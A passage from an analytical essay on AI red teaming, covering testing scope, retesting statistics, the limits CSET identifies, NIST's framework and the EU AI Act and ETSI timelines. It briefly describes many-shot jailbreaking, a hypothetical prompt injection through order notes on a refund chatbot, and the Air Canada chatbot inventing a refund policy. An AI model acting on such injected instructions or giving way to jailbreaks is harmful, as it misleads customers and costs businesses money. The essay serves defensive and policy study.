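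Giving testers broad context about a system as well as specific targets, as HackerOne's playbook recommends, is a reasonable answer to the objection. The company's newer guide adds bonuses for previously unknown failures. OpenAI's public program may also reward an unlisted flaw, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

Case-by-case rewards still favor listed harms, because a tester who pursues an unlisted one has to do the work before finding out whether it will be paid. Testers who depend on the money will probably choose the listed targets. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public leaderboard of successful reports, and perhaps of unsuccessful ones, which would at least let testers see what a sponsor has been willing to pay for.

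## Repeated testing and red teaming's place beside regulation

Even a carefully written scope describes a system that will soon change. The client may switch to a newer model, relax a guardrail that annoyed customers, or connect a chatbot to its payment records, and any of these changes can make last month's results outdated. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, HackerOne's policy counsel, Michael Woolslayer (2026), advises companies to decide beforehand which changes will trigger a new test, and lists new model versions, new tools and connectors, major changes to guardrails or policies, and new agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of tasks on its own.

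Attackers also invent new methods. In the BetaNews article, Sherrets gave the example of many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a prompt with examples of wrongdoing until the model complies. Anthropic's research tied the method to growing context windows, so a feature that customers wanted had also made a new attack possible. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, and it describes the field as "rapidly developing."

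In the playbook, Rice and colleagues recommend engagements of 15 to 60 days because the technology is changing so quickly. That is a slightly odd reason for a short test, because even if the test finishes before the system changes, its results will go out of date just as fast. HackerOne ran red teaming with no end date in at least a handful of cases, and Rice and colleagues say this approach pairs well with an existing bug bounty. HackerOne was more definite in its 2024 letter to NIST, saying that open-ended testing can be the most effective choice when systems change rapidly.

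Sherrets argued more broadly for repetition in an InfoWorld article, *The vital role of red teaming in safeguarding AI systems and data* (2024), saying that companies need a consistent process for finding and addressing AI risks, built around "continuous improvement." The two voice-scam articles call for "constant testing" but add little, since they don't say what to test or how often.

### The six-stage cycle

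The six stages in Sherrets's "AI Security 101" are easiest to follow with an example, such as an imaginary shop whose chatbot can issue refunds.

In the first stage, scoping and planning, the shop decides to test the chatbot together with its link to the payment system. During threat modeling, the team might think of a customer who hides instructions in the notes on an order. In scenario design, the team turns that idea into a test case with a dummy account and a fake purchase. The testers then run many versions of the attack and record what the chatbot does. In the analysis, they rank the flaws, explain what each could cost the business and recommend repairs. Finally, the shop makes the repairs, for instance by having an employee approve every refund over $50, and the testers try their attacks again.

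Retesting is harder than it sounds because the same attack doesn't always work. Sherrets told CSO Online (*AI red teaming comes of age*, 2026) that an attack might work once in 100 attempts, or 10 times, or 90. Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 1%. If the attempts are independent, ten retries have less than a 10% chance of revealing that the attack still works. Testers would need about 300 retries for a 95% chance. An attacker could easily make that many with a simple script.

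A client should therefore ask how many times the testers repeated an attack before they declared the flaw fixed. Rice and colleagues say that the image generator in their swastika example is now "far more resilient" against such abuse, but give no figures for a retest.

### Finding and fixing

Sherrets told Enterprise Security Tech that finding an issue and fixing it are very different things. He was worried that OpenAI might enforce its election rules only by banning accounts. Banning an account stops one user but leaves the model just as easy for the next one to trick.

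HackerOne's chief executive has since described the same problem in ordinary software. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said that vulnerability reports on the platform had risen 76% in a year while the share that proved valid held steady. Backlogs were growing, and companies' ability to respond lagged new threats by months and sometimes years. Sprague blamed much of the delay on handoffs, as a flaw passes from the person who finds it to others who confirm it, rank it and write the repair. HackerOne also sells help with repairs, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

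AI flaws can be harder still to repair. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but a model that gives dangerous advice may have no single faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may interfere with harmless answers, as Anthropic found when its improved filters raised more false alarms. A business that rents its model from another company may be unable to change it, but can still limit what the model can access. For something like the refund chatbot, that may be the better repair.

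Continuous testing is poor value if nobody has time to act on the results. The client pays for the attacks, then for people to check them, and ends up with a longer list of known problems. *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, a HackerOne post by Gautam based partly on a 2026 survey of 303 security leaders, reports that fewer than half of security teams continuously test for prompt injection. The company presents this as a gap in their defenses, but some of the teams that don't test continuously may have systems that rarely change, or a backlog to clear first.

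Sherrets doesn't say how often a company should test or how it should divide its budget between testing and repairs. A company could reasonably save every successful attack, have software rerun the collection after each update, and bring human testers back after a major change. Rerunning the saved attacks would catch old flaws that return but reveal little about new ones, and a filter that has learned to block those attacks may still miss reworded versions.

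### What red teaming leaves undone

"AI Security 101" ends with Sherrets's warning that red teaming "is not a silver bullet." It also describes red teaming as one of several practices that complement security and governance measures. Sherrets is less cautious in the InfoWorld article, calling red teaming "an effective and efficient method for companies to responsibly deploy AI" without discussing its limits.

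CSET (2025) examined those limits after a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and business. Its central complaint is that when a company announces it will red-team a model for safety, the public takes this as a guarantee that the model will be safe. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. CSET describes the results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, which may change with the model, its guardrails or the people on the team.

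CSET also states that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." Sherrets seems to disagree, since the six-stage cycle is supposed to strengthen the system over time. Much of this disagreement is over whether repairs count as part of red teaming, as they do for Sherrets but not for CSET. CSET's narrower definition is more useful to a buyer, because a contract for testing may not include repairs.

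Red teaming is weak even as a measurement. If testers find 40 flaws one year and 20 the next, the system may have improved, or the second team may have been less skilled or had less time. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its guardrails, so that the client can see how much they contribute. It also suggests comparing how much testers must alter a prompt to get past the guardrails on different versions of a model. Researchers can measure this by edit distance, roughly the number of characters or words that must change to turn one text into another. Sherrets's cycle has no equivalent to these measures, which would make repeated tests easier to compare but would not prove a system safe.

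Sherrets agrees with another of CSET's criticisms, that most exercises test a model in isolation. He told CSO Online that the model is only the engine, and that companies should "red team the entire car," including the databases, payment systems and internal workflows connected to the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) make much the same criticism, and the latter also recommends that red teams consider the people around a system.

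Sherrets gave the example of Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved travelers. A customer relied on it, and the dispute went to court. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. A red team posing as ordinary customers might have caught the error, but only if someone had thought to ask about bereavement fares. The airline could also have made the chatbot quote refund rules word for word from an approved page. This resembles another CSET suggestion, to restrict a model to a short list of permitted actions and use red teaming to check that it stays within them.

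Some harms involve no malfunction. An image generator can produce a flattering but fake photograph of a candidate without breaking any rule, and a campaign can then pass it off as real. When Enterprise Security Tech asked what else would protect elections, Sherrets answered "transparency." He said AI companies should do their best to watermark every image they generate, for example with Content Credentials, which attaches information about a file's origin. Campaigns should disclose how and why they use generative AI, and social media companies should be open about the content and targeting on their platforms.

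With these proposals, voters and researchers would know more about what they are looking at, but the proposals depend on cooperation from the people with the most to hide. A label can also identify an image as machine-made without showing that it is misleading. Sherrets presented transparency as a way to inform later decisions, which is probably about as much as it can achieve.

In its letter to NIST, HackerOne encourages organizations to publish statistics on the flaws they find and fix where possible, though Sherrets didn't ask AI companies in that interview to publish their red teaming results. Participants in the CSET workshop also wanted more openness, but CSET accepts that companies have reasons for secrecy, including proprietary data and the risk of helping attackers.

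### The US framework and the revoked order

When Rice and colleagues wrote the playbook, US policy seemed to favor their approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined AI red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government before deployment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than three weeks after InfoWorld published Sherrets's article, which describes red teaming as "in alignment with the US government's vision for responsible AI development." According to CSO Online, the revocation left standards largely to industry and voluntary frameworks.

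The best-known voluntary framework is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which groups an organization's work into four functions. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. Mapping means working out where a system operates and what could go wrong. Measuring means assessing those risks, including by testing before deployment and regularly afterward. Managing means deciding which risks to deal with and how. Red teaming belongs mostly under measuring and repairs under managing, so a company that only commissions red teaming has done a small part of what NIST recommends.

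No regulator enforces the framework, and its contents are changing. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A revision is in progress, so companies may get less federal guidance on political misinformation, the subject of Sherrets's 2024 interview.

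Sherrets has commented only briefly on NIST's work. The InfoWorld article says that agencies like NIST have released frameworks that allow flexibility and continuous improvement, and that companies adopting them can help guide future AI safety policy. Sherrets also argued that regulation "requires a deep understanding of what is being regulated," which was still missing. The article takes no position on how much governments should regulate AI.

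HackerOne's policy office was more specific in the 2024 letter, in which Ilona Cohen asked NIST for a technical guide to the purpose, method and metrics of each kind of AI test, so that people would stop confusing them. She called red teaming important but warned against substituting it for other safeguards, such as vulnerability management, the routine work of tracking and fixing known flaws. HackerOne sells both red teaming and services for handling vulnerability reports.

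By November 2025, Cohen wanted more than guidance. In *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Cohen proposed baseline standards for all AI systems and a requirement that companies and government agencies continually test for security vulnerabilities. Such a law might well improve security, but it would also make the testing sold by companies like HackerOne a compulsory purchase instead of an optional one.

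### The EU AI Act and the ETSI standard

The EU AI Act is binding and applies to companies outside Europe that offer AI systems there. There are no known comments by Sherrets on the Act, and HackerOne's interpretations of it come mainly from the company's policy staff.

The Act's clearest requirement for red teaming is in *Article 55*, which covers general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk," meaning that their effects could spread widely through society. Providers must evaluate these models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market. It allows either internal or independent external testing, so a provider can meet the duty without crowdsourcing.

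Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would not normally have this duty, although the Act's rules for high-risk systems may cover the bank if it uses AI to assess borrowers. Those rules will start later than planned under an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the revised dates.

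| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for testing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules | Officials can demand access to a model and evaluate it themselves |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Providers have a legal reason to check whether users can get such images |
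| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | Providers must keep monitoring their systems after release |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | The same monitoring duty reaches these products |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The December 2026 bans also limit how clients can define harm for a test. A company can still decide whether a picture of a wound breaks its rules, but in the EU it has no such choice about a sexual deepfake of a real person who didn't consent.

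HackerOne's posts are an unreliable guide to the timetable. Booth, in *What You Should Know About The Next Wave of EU AI Act*, told customers that the high-risk rules would take effect in August 2025, a year before the date then in the law. Gautam gave August 2026, which was right until the Omnibus moved it. Both posts urge readers to prepare, and a company that bought testing to meet either deadline would have acted sooner than the law required.

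The Act also requires something close to the watermarking that Sherrets asked for. Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this has applied since August 2 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that more than 180 organizations had signed a code of practice on the transparency rules by the time enforcement began. It is too early to tell how well the marks survive when people crop, copy or repost an image.

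On repeated testing, two documents go further than the text of Article 55. One is the EU's voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models. Booth and Woolslayer say in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the code includes frequent red teaming and bug bounties for the most advanced models, and that HackerOne recommended such measures during the drafting.

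The other is EN 304 223, a security standard the European standards body ETSI published in late 2025. It covers companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop models, so it applies to many businesses that Article 55 leaves out. Woolslayer reports that developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before deployment. They must also rerun evaluations on the models they use and treat a major update as a new release. The standard calls for contingency plans for flaws that are difficult to fix, such as those in a model the developer can't easily update.

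This is close to Sherrets's cycle, with the important difference that an auditor could check whether a company had followed it. ETSI's standard is not law, but Woolslayer expects it to influence regulators, auditors and corporate buyers. It encourages companies to use independent testers who know AI systems, and a small specialist firm could fit that description as well as a crowd could.
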